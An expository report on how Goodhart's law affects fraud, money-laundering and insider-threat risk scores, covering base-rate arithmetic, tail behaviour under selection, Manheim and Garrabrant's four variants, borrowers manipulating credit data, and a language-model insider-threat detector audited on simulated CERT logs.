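# When a risk score detects anomalies instead of the risk: Goodhart's law in fraud, crime and misuse detection

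## What a risk score measures and what Goodhart's law says

A risk score is a number that an organisation uses to rank cases by how likely or how serious some hidden wrong is. Banks score transfers for money laundering, tax offices score returns, welfare agencies score claims, and security teams score what employees and AI systems do on a network. Because the wrong itself is hard to see, the score has to be based on something visible, very often how unusual the case is. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to fail once somebody uses it for control. People now apply the law too loosely, to almost any disappointing score, including some that never worked and others that work about as well as they can given how rare the wrong is.

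### A bank that cannot see laundering

Suppose a bank wants to detect money laundering, the movement of criminal money through accounts until it looks legitimate. Laundering is the *target*, the risk the system is meant to detect. The bank's database records amounts, dates, countries and recipients, but not whether a transfer is laundering, so the bank models what each customer normally does and measures how far each new transfer departs from that. This departure is the *proxy*, an observable quantity that stands in for the target. A transfer that departs from the modeled pattern is an *anomaly*, and its *anomaly score* measures how unusual it is.

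The bank then picks a *threshold*, perhaps the score that only one transfer in a hundred exceeds. Each transfer that scores above it becomes a *flag*, a case for an employee to review. The employee either reports the customer to the authorities or closes the case, and the bank stores that outcome as a *label* for training next year's model.

The bank sends the most unusual transfers to reviewers first, so it has begun to use an anomaly score as a risk score, although the score itself has not changed. The label "report filed" records an employee's decision, and the employee may never find out whether the customer was laundering money. If the bank then counts filed reports as laundering found, and trains its models or pays its managers accordingly, the proxy has replaced the target. This report calls that *substitution*.

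### Rare, distant or badly predicted

The statistician D. M. Hawkins gave the standard definition of an anomaly in 1980, and *Deep Anomaly Detection in Text* (Manolache, 2021) repeats it: an observation that "deviates so much from the other observations as to arouse suspicions" that a different mechanism produced it. That mechanism may be legitimate, such as buying a house rather than groceries.

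In practice, "anomaly" has at least three meanings. *Should I Raise the Red Flag?* (Zohrevand and Glässer, 2019), a review of scoring methods in computer security, distinguishes *rare* events, which have a low frequency in the data; *distinct* events, which lie far from the rest, for example from the nearest cluster of similar records; and *abnormal* events, which diverge from what a model of normal behaviour predicted.

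These meanings pick out different cases. A payment of 500 pounds is common across the bank, but a model will predict it badly for a customer who has never spent more than 30. Four hundred near-identical transfers through newly opened accounts may lie far from ordinary payments, but there are too many of them to be rare. Zohrevand and Glässer note that detectors based on rarity tend to do well when anomalies make up 1 to 10% of the data, but may miss attacks that flood a network with traffic, which can make up more than 30% of it.

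None of the three meanings involves harm, and it helps to look at an actual formula to see how completely harm is absent. One score in the same review, "bits of rarity", is

score(x) = −log₂ P(x),

where P(x) is the probability that the model gives to event x. A transfer with a probability of 1 in 1,024 scores 10, and one with a probability of about 1 in a million scores 20. Probability is the only input. A widow who sells the family house and a launderer who moves the same sum in the same way get the same score, and if the model contains no fact that separates them, no refinement of the logarithm will. The threshold does not help either. A rule that flags the most unusual 1% of transfers will flag 1% of them in a month with no laundering whatever.

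Zohrevand and Glässer conclude that high accuracy at finding anomalies does not guarantee reliable detection of malicious acts. Unusual activity can be benign, and attackers usually try to blend in with normal activity. Manolache, using bank fraud as an example, does not want an automatic detector to mark unusual but benign transactions as fraudulent, and suggests that a graded score lets the bank pass such cases to a person. That is sensible if the person has some way to find out whether the transaction is fraudulent, which the score does not settle.

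### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

Goodhart's law began as a joke about monetary policy. In his memoir, *Whither Now?*, Goodhart recalls estimating, at the Bank of England around 1970, how much money people in the United Kingdom wished to hold at given incomes and interest rates. He found the relationship quite stable. The Bank used this as one argument for abolishing its direct limits on bank lending, because if the relationship held, interest rates alone could control the money supply. In the two years after the new system was introduced in 1971, the broad measure of money, which included interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than the relationship predicted. What Goodhart calls "my" demand function had broken down within a couple of years of being estimated. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of his original paper on the episode, calls the experience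 "troublesome and at times unhappy".

Similar relationships were breaking down in most developed countries. Goodhart noticed that the breakdown was almost always worst for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He made this observation in what he calls a jocular footnote, written for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. The usual wording, which Goodhart (2006) still used three decades later, is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

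The words "tend to" matter because the relationship for the narrow measure of money stayed stable through the same years. Goodhart's memoir leaves them out and says that the regularity collapses, which is more than his own evidence supports. Critics blamed the British breakdown on lax monetary policy, but Goodhart mostly blamed the new rules. These encouraged banks to compete so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it. On his account, the measure rose partly because banks and borrowers had new reasons to do the things it counted.

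The sentence that most people quote is a later one: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, and its subject was the auditing of British universities. Strathern (1997) adapted the paper from a lecture at Girton College, Cambridge, and took the thought from Keith Hoskin, who had written much the same thing about accountability a year earlier. Her example was examination results. The more a good degree becomes what everyone expects, the worse it separates one student from another. (Strathern's "target" is a figure that people try to hit. In the vocabulary of the bank example that figure is the proxy, and the word target keeps its other sense, the risk itself.)

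Campbell's law is the idea closest to Goodhart's law, and is perhaps more useful for risk scores. The American psychologist Donald Campbell set it out in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a paper on how to evaluate government programmes. He argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor.

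Campbell had evidence for both parts. In a text reprinted as Campbell (2011), he describes police departments whose superiors judged them by clearance rates, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could raise the rate by failing to record complaints, or by recording them only after solving the crime. They could also raise it through plea bargaining, in which a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, whose fieldwork Campbell relies on, believed that many of these burglars were confessing to crimes they had not committed. The use of clearance rates to judge police therefore made the statistic false and sentencing worse.

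Campbell also compares two sets of numbers from his own region, where people distrusted the voting statistics but widely trusted the census. He argued that this was because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had hardly used the census for anything until recently. A single comparison is weak evidence, but this one isolates the variable he cared about, which is how much depends on a number.

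Accounting researchers call the psychological side of substitution *surrogation*, the tendency of managers to lose sight of what a measure represents and act as though the measure were that thing. It has appeared in experiments even when nobody's pay depended on the measure.

### Most flags can be false when nothing has gone wrong

The most common complaint about risk scores is that they raise too many false alarms. This usually happens because fraud is rare, though people often offer it as proof of Goodhart's law. Suppose an agency scores 1,000,000 cases, of which 1% are fraudulent (the *base rate*), and the score catches 80% of the fraud but wrongly flags 5% of the honest cases. The million cases then divide as follows:

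| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 49,500 | 57,500 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 940,500 | 942,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 57,500 flags, 8,000 are right. The *precision*, meaning the share of flagged cases in which the target is really present, is therefore about 14%, and roughly six out of every seven people under review have done nothing wrong. The reason is that honest cases outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so a small slice of the honest group is larger than most of the fraudulent group. In general, with base rate b, share of fraud caught c, and share of honest cases flagged f,

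precision = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f).

If fraud is ten times rarer, at 0.1%, the same score has a precision of about 1.6%. To make even half of the flags correct at the original base rate, the agency would have to cut its false flags from 5% of honest cases to about 0.8%. Reading "catches 80% of fraud" as "80% of the people it flags are fraudsters" is the *base-rate fallacy*, which Zohrevand and Glässer list among the reasons why good thresholds are hard to find. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because the score in the table gets almost 95% of cases right, while a system that never flagged anybody would get 99% right and catch no fraud.

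This calculation doesn't involve Goodhart's law, because nobody has optimized for the score or reacted to it. The precision would still be 14% if the agency had calculated the scores and never used them. The score is informative, since a flagged case is about 14 times as likely to be fraudulent as a case drawn at random. Whether 14% is acceptable depends on what a review costs the agency and how it affects an honest claimant. A cheap, harmless second look may well be worth it.

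Now suppose fraudsters learn what raises the score, and the share of fraudulent cases it flags falls from 80% to 40%. The flags now contain 4,000 fraudulent cases and the same 49,500 honest ones, so precision drops to about 7.5%. This is an example of Goodhart's law, because the score became less accurate once fraudsters adapted to it. If the agency looks only at its caseload, it will see the number of flags fall by 7% and might conclude that fraud is going down.

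### Three ways for a score to lose its target

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that writers have used the term so broadly that its meaning may be ambiguous, and they divide it into several failure modes. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists these as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. For detection systems, a coarser division is mostly sufficient, but it has to include one failure that is not an instance of Goodhart's law.

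*A proxy can be poor from the start.* Unusual transfers might have had little to do with laundering on the day the bank switched the system on, because launderers in that country used ordinary, regular payments through restaurants. Or the labels might have recorded something else, such as paperwork errors. This is a measurement mistake that can happen without any pressure on the proxy, and the bank could in principle have discovered it beforehand.

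*A proxy can fail when someone selects only its extreme values.* Unusualness might correlate fairly well with laundering across all transfers but hardly at all among the hundred most unusual ones, which could be inheritances, company takeovers and typing errors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from 2026, argues that a positive correlation between proxy and target in a reference population is limited evidence, and does not imply that whatever maximises the proxy also maximises the target. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), harder selection stays useful when extreme values of the target are more common than extreme values of the gap between proxy and target, and can become useless or harmful when extreme gaps are more common.

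*A proxy can fail because someone responds to it.* Launderers may split their payments, reviewers may file reports to protect themselves, and a model may learn whatever its training rewards. Zohrevand and Glässer describe an attacker who knows that a detector keeps updating its threshold. The attacker feeds it false data that stays within the tolerated range but differs enough to shift the threshold, until a real attack passes as normal. The people who respond need not be the people under suspicion, as in Campbell's example of police officers.

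To tell these failures apart, the bank needs to know whether some of the transfers it did not flag were laundering. It usually knows outcomes only for the cases it chose to check, a problem known as *selective labels*. Two of the failures can occur even if nobody changes their behavior in response to the score. The bank could distinguish these two by thoroughly investigating randomly chosen transfers from every level of the score, using data from before the score came into use. If the share of laundering barely rises with the score anywhere, the proxy was poor from the start. If the share rises through most of the range and then flattens or falls near the top, the proxy fails at extreme scores. The bank would need to draw extra cases from the top, because a plain random sample would contain very few of them.

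If people respond to a score, it tracks laundering less well after they begin to act on it than it did in the old data. But a decline after launch is weak evidence of a response on its own, because customers' habits also change for unrelated reasons, and a model of normal behaviour becomes less accurate as they do. Better evidence would be payments bunching just under the threshold, or a similar bank without the score where the old relationship still holds. Goodhart's comparison between the two measures of money has the same form as this comparison between banks, since the measure that the Bank relied on broke down and the other did not. His comparison is also imperfect, because the broad measure included the interest-bearing deposits for which banks had just begun to compete, so it might have broken down even if the Bank had never relied on it.

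The right remedy depends on why the score fails. Keeping the rule secret may slow down people who would otherwise evade it, but it does not fix a proxy that never tracked laundering or a threshold so high that only house sales and typing errors exceed it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a proxy needs validation under the selection and interventions it will guide. It adds that not every proxy becomes harmful under pressure, and that more pressure does not always worsen performance.

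## Why a higher threshold can catch a smaller share of real cases

Raising the threshold of a risk score can lower its precision, the share of flagged people who are guilty, even when the score looks very good by ordinary standards. An agency with too many false alarms will usually raise its threshold so that it flags fewer people. It expects to miss more fraud as a result and may accept that, but it probably does not expect the people it still flags to be less likely to be guilty.

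### A million people and four thresholds

Suppose an agency scores 1,000,000 people on how unusual their claims are. Of these, 980,000 are ordinary honest people, whose scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Another 10,000 are fraudsters, whose scores average 2, also with a standard deviation of 1. The last 10,000 are honest people with unusual lives, such as seasonal workers or people who spend half the year abroad. Their scores average 2 as well, but with a standard deviation of 2, because some of these lives are only slightly odd and others are very odd indeed. The agency flags the following numbers of people:

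| Threshold | Ordinary honest people | Honest people with unusual lives | Fraudsters | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,295 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 15% |
| 3 | 1,323 | 3,085 | 1,587 | 26% |
| 4 | 31 | 1,587 | 228 | 12% |
| 5 | fewer than 1 | 668 | 13 | 2% |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 removes 94% of the flagged ordinary people and only 68% of the flagged fraudsters, so precision rises. Hardly any ordinary people are still flagged at 3, and raising the threshold to 4 removes 86% of the remaining fraudsters but only about half of the honest people with unusual lives. A score of 5 is three standard deviations above the average fraudster but only one and a half above the average seasonal worker, so a threshold of 5 is better at detecting seasonal workers than fraudsters.

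The score works fairly well overall. If the agency picked one fraudster and one honest person at random, the fraudster would have the higher score about 92% of the time. But that figure averages over the whole population, and the agency acts only on the people with the highest scores.

Precision drops sharply because the honest people with unusual lives have the wider spread of scores. If their standard deviation were 1, like everyone else's, precision would rise from 15% to 35%, 47% and 49% at the same four thresholds. If the fraudsters had the wider spread instead, precision would reach 98% at a threshold of 5. It would also reach 98% if the agency could use some other fact to exclude the 10,000 honest people with unusual lives. Reducing their number would help less. With 1,000 of them instead of 10,000, precision would rise to about 60% near a threshold of 3.5, then fall to 17% at 5.

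### Thin tails and thick tails

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the general problem with a very simple model,

M = G + ξ.

Here M is the measure, G is the goal, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy between them. For a fraud score, M is the score, G is the part that comes from fraud, and ξ is everything else that makes a case look unusual, such as house sales and typing errors. If G is 1 for a fraudulent case and 0 for an honest one, the average of G among flagged cases is the precision.

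El-Mhamdi and Hoang keep only the top fraction α of scores and ask whether M and G are still correlated within that fraction. For most of their results, they assume that the discrepancy ξ is independent of G, so it has the same distribution whether or not a case is fraudulent. Whether the correlation survives then depends on the *tail* of the discrepancy, meaning how quickly its extreme values become rare.

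It helps to ask how far a discrepancy will overshoot, on average, once it has passed some high level x. A normal discrepancy overshoots by less and less as x grows. An exponential discrepancy always overshoots by the same average amount. The overshoot of a power-law discrepancy, whose probability density falls off like x to the power −β, grows in proportion to x:

E[ξ | ξ ≥ x] = x + x/(β − 2).

Now take a threshold m. A case with goal value g can pass it only if its discrepancy is at least m − g. With a power-law discrepancy, the average score of such a case, once it has passed, is

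m + (m − g)/(β − 2),

which goes down as g goes up. With β = 5 and a threshold of 10, flagged cases with g = 0 have an average score of about 13.3, and flagged cases with g = 1 have an average of 13. The honest cases needed a bigger discrepancy to get over the threshold, and power-law discrepancies that big tend to overshoot by more. Within the flagged group, therefore, a higher score is evidence of less fraud, and the correlation is negative. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this *strong* Goodhart. With an exponential discrepancy and a bounded goal, the correlation among top scorers is exactly zero beyond a certain threshold. The measure has then stopped being useful, but pushing it further does no damage, and they call this *weak* Goodhart.

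When both the goal and the discrepancy are normal, the correlation also goes to zero, but extremely slowly. Writing ε for the standard deviation of the discrepancy divided by that of the goal, they show that the correlation in the top fraction α is approximately

1 / (ε √(2 ln(1/α) − ln ln(1/α²) − ln 2π))

when α is very small. To get a feel for how slow this is, start with a correlation of 0.9 in the whole population. It is still about 0.54 among the top 1%, and about 0.36 among the top one in a million.

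A fading correlation is also less serious than it sounds. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat the correlation as only a first check and recommend looking at the average value of the goal among the selected cases. In the normal case, they find that this average keeps rising while the correlation disappears, provided the goal varies more than the discrepancy, and they call this *benign*. An agency should mostly agree, because it wants to know how many of its flags are fraud and can accept a score that no longer ranks the flagged cases.

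The average does much worse when the discrepancy has a thick tail. In a numerical example with a bounded goal and a power-law discrepancy, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the average goal first rises with the threshold, then drops sharply, and ends up where it would have been with no selection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that this happens whenever the discrepancy is independent of the goal and its tail is both thick enough and sufficiently thicker than the goal's. For a fraud score, the end point is the base rate, so the people with the highest scores would be no more likely to be fraudsters than people drawn at random.

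### A rule of thumb and what it assumes

El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn their power-law results into a rule of thumb. If the correlation between measure and goal in the whole population is ρ, it can be counterproductive to select a fraction smaller than about

α = √(1/ρ² − 1).

A correlation of 0.9 would be excellent for a fraud score, but under the rule the agency should select at least the top 49% (the formula gives 48%). At 0.99, the minimum is the top 14%. To safely select only the top 1%, the agency would need a correlation of 0.99995.

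This rule rests on strong assumptions, so it does not show that practically every detection system is far too selective. The discrepancy must follow a power law and be independent of the goal, and the goal must be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The mathematics behind the rule also describes very small discrepancies, which a correlation of 0.9 does not imply. For normal distributions, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a different limit, roughly α = exp(−1/(2ε²)). This allows selection down to the top 12% at a correlation of 0.9, and down to about one case in 50 billion at 0.99. In another of their examples, where both the goal and the discrepancy follow power laws, the harm starts only when selection reaches about the top one in four million.

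The same correlation of 0.99 is compatible with a limit of 14% and with a limit of one in 50 billion. The figures of 49% and 14% are better read as a warning that a high correlation does very little to determine the limit than as limits for any actual agency. The limit depends on the tails of both quantities, and an agency that investigates only the cases it flags will find it hard to learn either tail. In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz treats a wrong belief about the random part of a system as a separate type of error, and gives the example of planners who assume that accident severities have a thin tail and so prepare too little for the worst accidents.

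El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a system that recommends content to a user. The measure's only error is that it underestimates how much past content shapes the user's tastes. Across 100,000 candidate systems, the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.8. The best candidate has a true score of 56,539, while the one that the measure ranks first has a true score of 986. They rightly do not regard this toy simulation as compelling evidence about practice, but it shows that a measure can have a correlation of 0.8 with the goal and still rank first a candidate that is far worse than the best.

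### When harder selection still helps

A sensible objection is that a noisy measure is usually much better than none, and that selecting harder on it usually helps. *Constructing Goodhart*, a blog post on modelling Goodhart's law, begins with a case where this is true. If a proxy consists of the thing you want plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, it makes sense to maximise the proxy as hard as you can, because its highest values will tend to contain a lot of what you want as well as a lot of noise. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives a mathematical version, in which the measure and the goal are jointly normal with a positive correlation. Each extra unit of the measure then brings the same expected gain in the goal, however high the measure already is.

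The objection is correct if the discrepancy is independent of the goal and has a tail thinner than an exponential. A fraud score with normally distributed noise of the same size for everyone meets both conditions, so the agency can raise the threshold as far as it likes and precision will climb towards 100%. If the noise is independent but has a thick tail, precision falls back towards the base rate at high thresholds, and the extra selectivity is wasted effort. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* adds that precision cannot fall below the base rate under independence, so selection is never worse than choosing at random.

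Without independence, that guarantee no longer holds. In the example of the million people, a threshold of 5 still gives a precision of 2%, twice the base rate. At a threshold of 6, precision is about 0.14%, and the agency would do better to pick people at random. Precision falls because honest people's discrepancies extend much further than fraudsters' do, even though all the distributions in the example are normal and no single group has a thick tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove an extreme version of this, in which the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. The expected goal still falls without limit as selection gets stricter, because the discrepancy's tail is thickest where the goal is worst.

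The independence assumption seems to me weakest where there is an opponent, as in fraud. A competent fraudster tries to look ordinary, while an honest person who works on oil rigs and is paid in three currencies has no reason to. I would therefore expect the most extreme scores to belong disproportionately to honest people.

The objection also assumes that the agency picks cases from a fixed pool. Often a measure also guides effort, which involves trade-offs. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two goods, x and y, whose total is what matters, and a limited budget for producing them. Someone who can measure only x pushes it as high as possible and ends with a total of about 4.25, all of it x. That is worse than starting with 3 of each, but slightly better than starting with 2 of each. Suppose x is the number of flags an investigation unit closes and y is the care it takes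 over them. A unit that has been wasting time may well improve when its managers start counting closed flags, while a unit that already balances speed and care will probably get worse.

### Four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant sort such failures into the four variants listed in the previous section. Selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal variants. The causal variant requires the organisation using the measure to intervene, and the adversarial variant requires another party with different aims.

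*Regressional* failure comes from ordinary noise. Suppose a fraud unit takes the 100 highest-scoring claimants in January and scores them again in February. Their average will almost certainly be lower, though nobody has changed, because some of them were in the top 100 only because they had an unusual month. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat, since the unit can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to discount a high score. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that regressional failure does not seem to be what the original law was about. The objection is reasonable, because the relationship Goodhart studied broke down, whereas the relationship between score and fraud here was always noisy and is still intact.

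In the *extremal* variant, selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, a security team's past cases might involve employees who downloaded up to a few hundred files a day, with more downloads meaning a higher chance of theft. If the team then flags the accounts with the most downloads, it may find the company's backup software, which downloads 100,000 files a day. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes. The team may have fitted too simple a curve to a limited range of data, or a different process may operate at the extremes. Their example of the second cause is a gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate.

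The line between regressional and extremal Goodhart failure is not sharp. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* classifies heavy-tailed noise as a regressional failure, but the effect of such noise on a fraud score looks a lot like extremal failure, because precision rises and then falls as the threshold increases.

In *causal* failure, the organisation's own actions break the link between the signal and the risk. Say a tax office notices that firms which file late commit more fraud, because firms in financial trouble tend to do both. Auditing the late filers would be selection, and could work well. If the office instead sends reminders until every firm files on time, the fraud continues and the office has lost a useful clue. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from AI training, where answers are long because they are informative, but selecting for length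 produces longer answers that are no better.

The *adversarial* variant covers both a launderer who studies the bank's rules and a reviewer who reports flimsy cases because the bank pays per report. Manheim and Garrabrant call the second kind of response a "cobra effect", after a perhaps legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful. This seems right for detection, since the bank can change how it pays reviewers but not what launderers earn.

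### Borrowers who improve their own data

Gamba and Hennesy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, work out an adversarial case in detail. A lender wants to predict whether borrowers will repay. It has clean data on earlier borrowers, who had no reason to falsify anything because nobody was using the data to set their interest rates. In the simplest version, a borrower's probability of repaying is

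a + bx,

where x is some financial fact, such as a measure of a firm's assets relative to its debts, and b is how much that fact matters.

The lender now announces this formula and uses it to set interest rates. From then on it sees only a reported x, which borrowers can inflate with some effort or expense. Inflating x lowers the interest rate most for borrowers with weak scores, so they have the strongest incentive to do it. When the lender re-estimates the formula on the new borrowers, a, b or both come out lower than in the clean data.

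In this model, the estimates stay stable only if b = 0, meaning that x never helped to predict repayment. The published formula then gives borrowers no reason to inflate x, and even if they inflated it for some other reason, x and repayment would still be unrelated in the new data.

Unstable estimates do not always mean bad predictions. Suppose a lender predicts the chance of repayment as a + bx, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.25, and every borrower inflates x by 0.2. A borrower whose true x is 1 has a 75% chance of repaying but appears to have an 80% chance. The lender can correct this by lowering a to 0.45, since 0.45 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.75. Gamba and Hennesy prove that this correction restores all of the original accuracy if borrowers can inflate only by one fixed amount and doing so is easy enough that they all do it. Accuracy suffers when only some borrowers inflate, because a high reported figure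 may then be either true or inflated. Even then the loss can be small. In their linear example with inflation of a fixed size, manipulation adds at most about 0.00004 to the average squared error.

Ignoring x would not solve the lender's problem, because borrowers would then stop inflating it and it would become informative again. A lender that thinks ahead may do better by giving x less weight than the clean data justify, which discourages manipulation. Where inflation comes in one fixed size and x is a strong predictor, Gamba and Hennesy find that the lender can even do better by giving x more weight, so that every borrower inflates it by the same amount and the lender can subtract that amount.

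A fraud agency can hardly expect that. Fraudsters have far more reason than honest claimants to find out what raises a fraud score, so the two groups will not adjust their data equally. Suppose that each fraudster in the example of the million people learns to lower his score by 1, while nobody else changes anything. To keep catching 1,587 fraudsters, the agency has to lower the threshold from 3 to 2, which increases the number of honest people it flags from about 4,400 to more than 27,000.

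## Insider-threat detection: unusual days as signs of misuse

An insider threat is someone who misuses access their organisation gave them for their job, such as an engineer who copies confidential designs before leaving for a competitor. The engineer logs in with her own password and opens folders she is allowed to open, so she may never break an explicit rule. Security teams therefore look for days when an employee's activity is unusual, much as the bank looked for unusual transfers.

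### How a language model scores a day

A language model is a program that predicts text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. To turn one into a detector, an engineer writes out each employee's day as a short text covering logins, emails, file copies and so on, and trains the model on the days of employees with no recorded misuse. The model then processes a new day, and the engineer notes what probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The day's score is its average *surprisal*,

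s = −(1/T) Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens),

where T is the number of tokens. With natural logarithms, a token that had a probability of 90% adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one that had a probability of 1% adds about 4.6. Apart from the units, this is the "bits of rarity" formula averaged over a document.

The training days contain no misuse, so the model doesn't learn what theft looks like. An innocent day can score high because it is unusual, such as when an employee moves her files to a new laptop. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) points out two other sources of high scores. The employee may differ from the people in the training data, or the record may contain fields that are hard to predict for anybody.

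Averaging the surprisals over the day's tokens also makes a theft harder to detect when the thief does a lot of ordinary work. Suppose a theft adds 50 to the sum of the surprisals. This raises the score by 0.25 on a quiet day of 200 tokens, but by only 0.05 on a busy day of 1,000 tokens.

### Splitting the score into person and conduct

Angdembay audited detectors of this kind on release r4.2 of the CERT data, simulated office logs used in most insider-threat research. The release covers 1,000 fictional employees from January 2010 to June 2011. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), it contains about 32.8 million activities, including 7,316 that experts inserted to represent misuse by 70 employees.

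The main detector was a version of Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model, trained on 287,827 days. Angdembay tested it on 42,468 days from 149 employees (the 70 insiders and 79 others) whose records were not used in training. Of these days, 1,362 were *incident days*, on which an insider was carrying out a scripted misdeed. Not everything the insider did on such a day was malicious.

Each day's text begins with a profile, which gives the date, the employee's place in the organisation and some simulated personality scores. The rest describes behaviour: how many sessions the employee had and what happened in them. The score is an average over tokens, so it is exactly the average of a profile score and a behaviour score, weighted by the number of tokens in each part. Angdembay could therefore score the same predictions three times, using all the tokens, only the profile or only the behaviour.

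The usual measure of such a score is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen incident day scores higher than a randomly chosen normal day. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. The *pooled* AUROC compares incident days with normal days of any employee. The *within-user* AUROC compares each insider's incident days only with that insider's own normal days and averages the results over the 70 insiders.

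| Tokens in the score | Pooled AUROC | Within-user AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Profile only | 0.464 | 0.523 |
| Behaviour only | 0.843 | 0.851 |

The profile part of the score was close to useless, and slightly worse than chance on the pooled measure. Leaving it out, with the model and its predictions unchanged, raised the within-user AUROC by 0.167 (95% interval 0.123 to 0.214) and improved the ranking for 58 of the 70 insiders. The full score had been averaging a fairly good signal about conduct with a measure of how predictable the employee's profile was.

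Nobody had gamed the detector, and the AUROC covers all scores rather than just the extreme ones, so this proxy was poor from the start, or at least much poorer than it needed to be.

### The right person or the right day

An analyst investigating one employee wants to know which of that employee's days to look at. The pooled AUROC barely measures how well a detector identifies them, because only 0.47% of the pairs it compares in Angdembay's data are days of the same person. If a detector went from ranking each insider's days at random to ranking them perfectly, and nothing else changed, the pooled AUROC would rise by only about 0.002.

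A detector could give every insider the same high score every day, including the days before the misuse began, and give everyone else a low score. Its pooled AUROC could be high because it would score every insider above every innocent colleague, but its within-user AUROC would be exactly 0.5 because each insider's score would never change. If the insiders happened to have unusual jobs, the detector might have learned only to identify people with unusual jobs.

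Scoring behaviour alone raised the pooled AUROC from 0.663 to 0.843, so Angdembay's claim that the pooled figure hides the gain is a little too strong. Anyone using it to choose between the two scores would have chosen correctly. However, the pooled figure does not show whether a good result comes from picking out people or picking out days. A company needs to do both, because an analyst can't study an employee's days until something has drawn attention to that employee. Angdembay also warns that better ranking within users does not establish better detection at the threshold where a company would send alerts.

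Some detectors score employees rather than days. In *A Graph Based Framework for Malicious Insider Threat Detection*, Gamachchi, Sun and Boztaş (2017) scored the 331 CERT employees in three job roles, using 50 quantities calculated for each employee over the whole period. Five of the 50 were personality scores, such as agreeableness and neuroticism, included because the researchers regarded psychological behaviour as linked to insider attacks. But a fixed trait has the same value on the day of a theft as on every other day, and an employee can raise suspicion by having a rare personality.

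An employee's profile can still affect the score when only their behaviour is scored. Angdembay took each incident day and swapped in another employee's job details and personality scores, leaving the behaviour unchanged. The average surprisal of the behaviour rose by about 0.15, as if each token had become roughly 14% less probable. The same language model without the extra training on office logs showed practically no change, so the detector had learned this from the logs. The effect may be legitimate, even though it means that two people who do the same thing can get different scores. Copying source code is ordinary for a programmer and odd for a receptionist, and a detector that could not use that fact would probably be worse.

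Explanations of a flag can have the same fault. One method looks for *features*, recurring patterns of activity inside the model, that are more active on incident days than on other people's days. Angdembay found that for one of the five selected features, a single employee accounted for 83% of the activity among the insiders used for the selection. Removing all five made the model's predictions of behaviour worse, but if anything by a smaller amount on incident days than on matched normal days. An analyst would be wrong to take these features as signs of insider behaviour.

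### What invented employees cannot show

All of these AUROC figures come from data about invented employees. Glasser and Lindauer, who helped create the CERT data, were candid about its limits in *Bridging the Gap* (2013). They made the data for a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, because companies can rarely share real records of their employees. In one of their scenarios, an employee whose colleagues have lost their jobs becomes dissatisfied, starts arriving late and uploads company documents to Dropbox.

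Glasser and Lindauer argue that simulated data can confirm that a system detects the 0.1% of users who use removable USB drives most often, because that is a claim about the system. Such data cannot confirm that those users are more likely to be malicious insiders, because the answer depends on what the programmers decided the malicious employees would do. The programmers had no comparable real data to draw on, so they chose most of the parameters ad hoc. At best, Glasser and Lindauer write, a test on such data can confirm that a system detects threats that fit the data producers' own models of malicious and normal behaviour.

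A risk score depends on the second hypothesis. A result of 0.843 on the CERT data shows that a detector can find scripted misuse among scripted routine activity. Neither that result nor further work on the same files can establish whether real thieves have more unusual days than real employees facing a deadline.

Real innocent behaviour is also likely to be less predictable. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Facade*, a paper on Google's detector, that the CERT employees are so predictable that tests on them may underestimate false alarms. Insiders are far too common in r4.2, at 7% of employees. In one subset, 1.26% of the daily records were malicious, and the most precise configuration researchers tried had a precision of 22.5%. If malicious days were a hundred times rarer and the detector otherwise performed the same, its precision would be about 0.3%.

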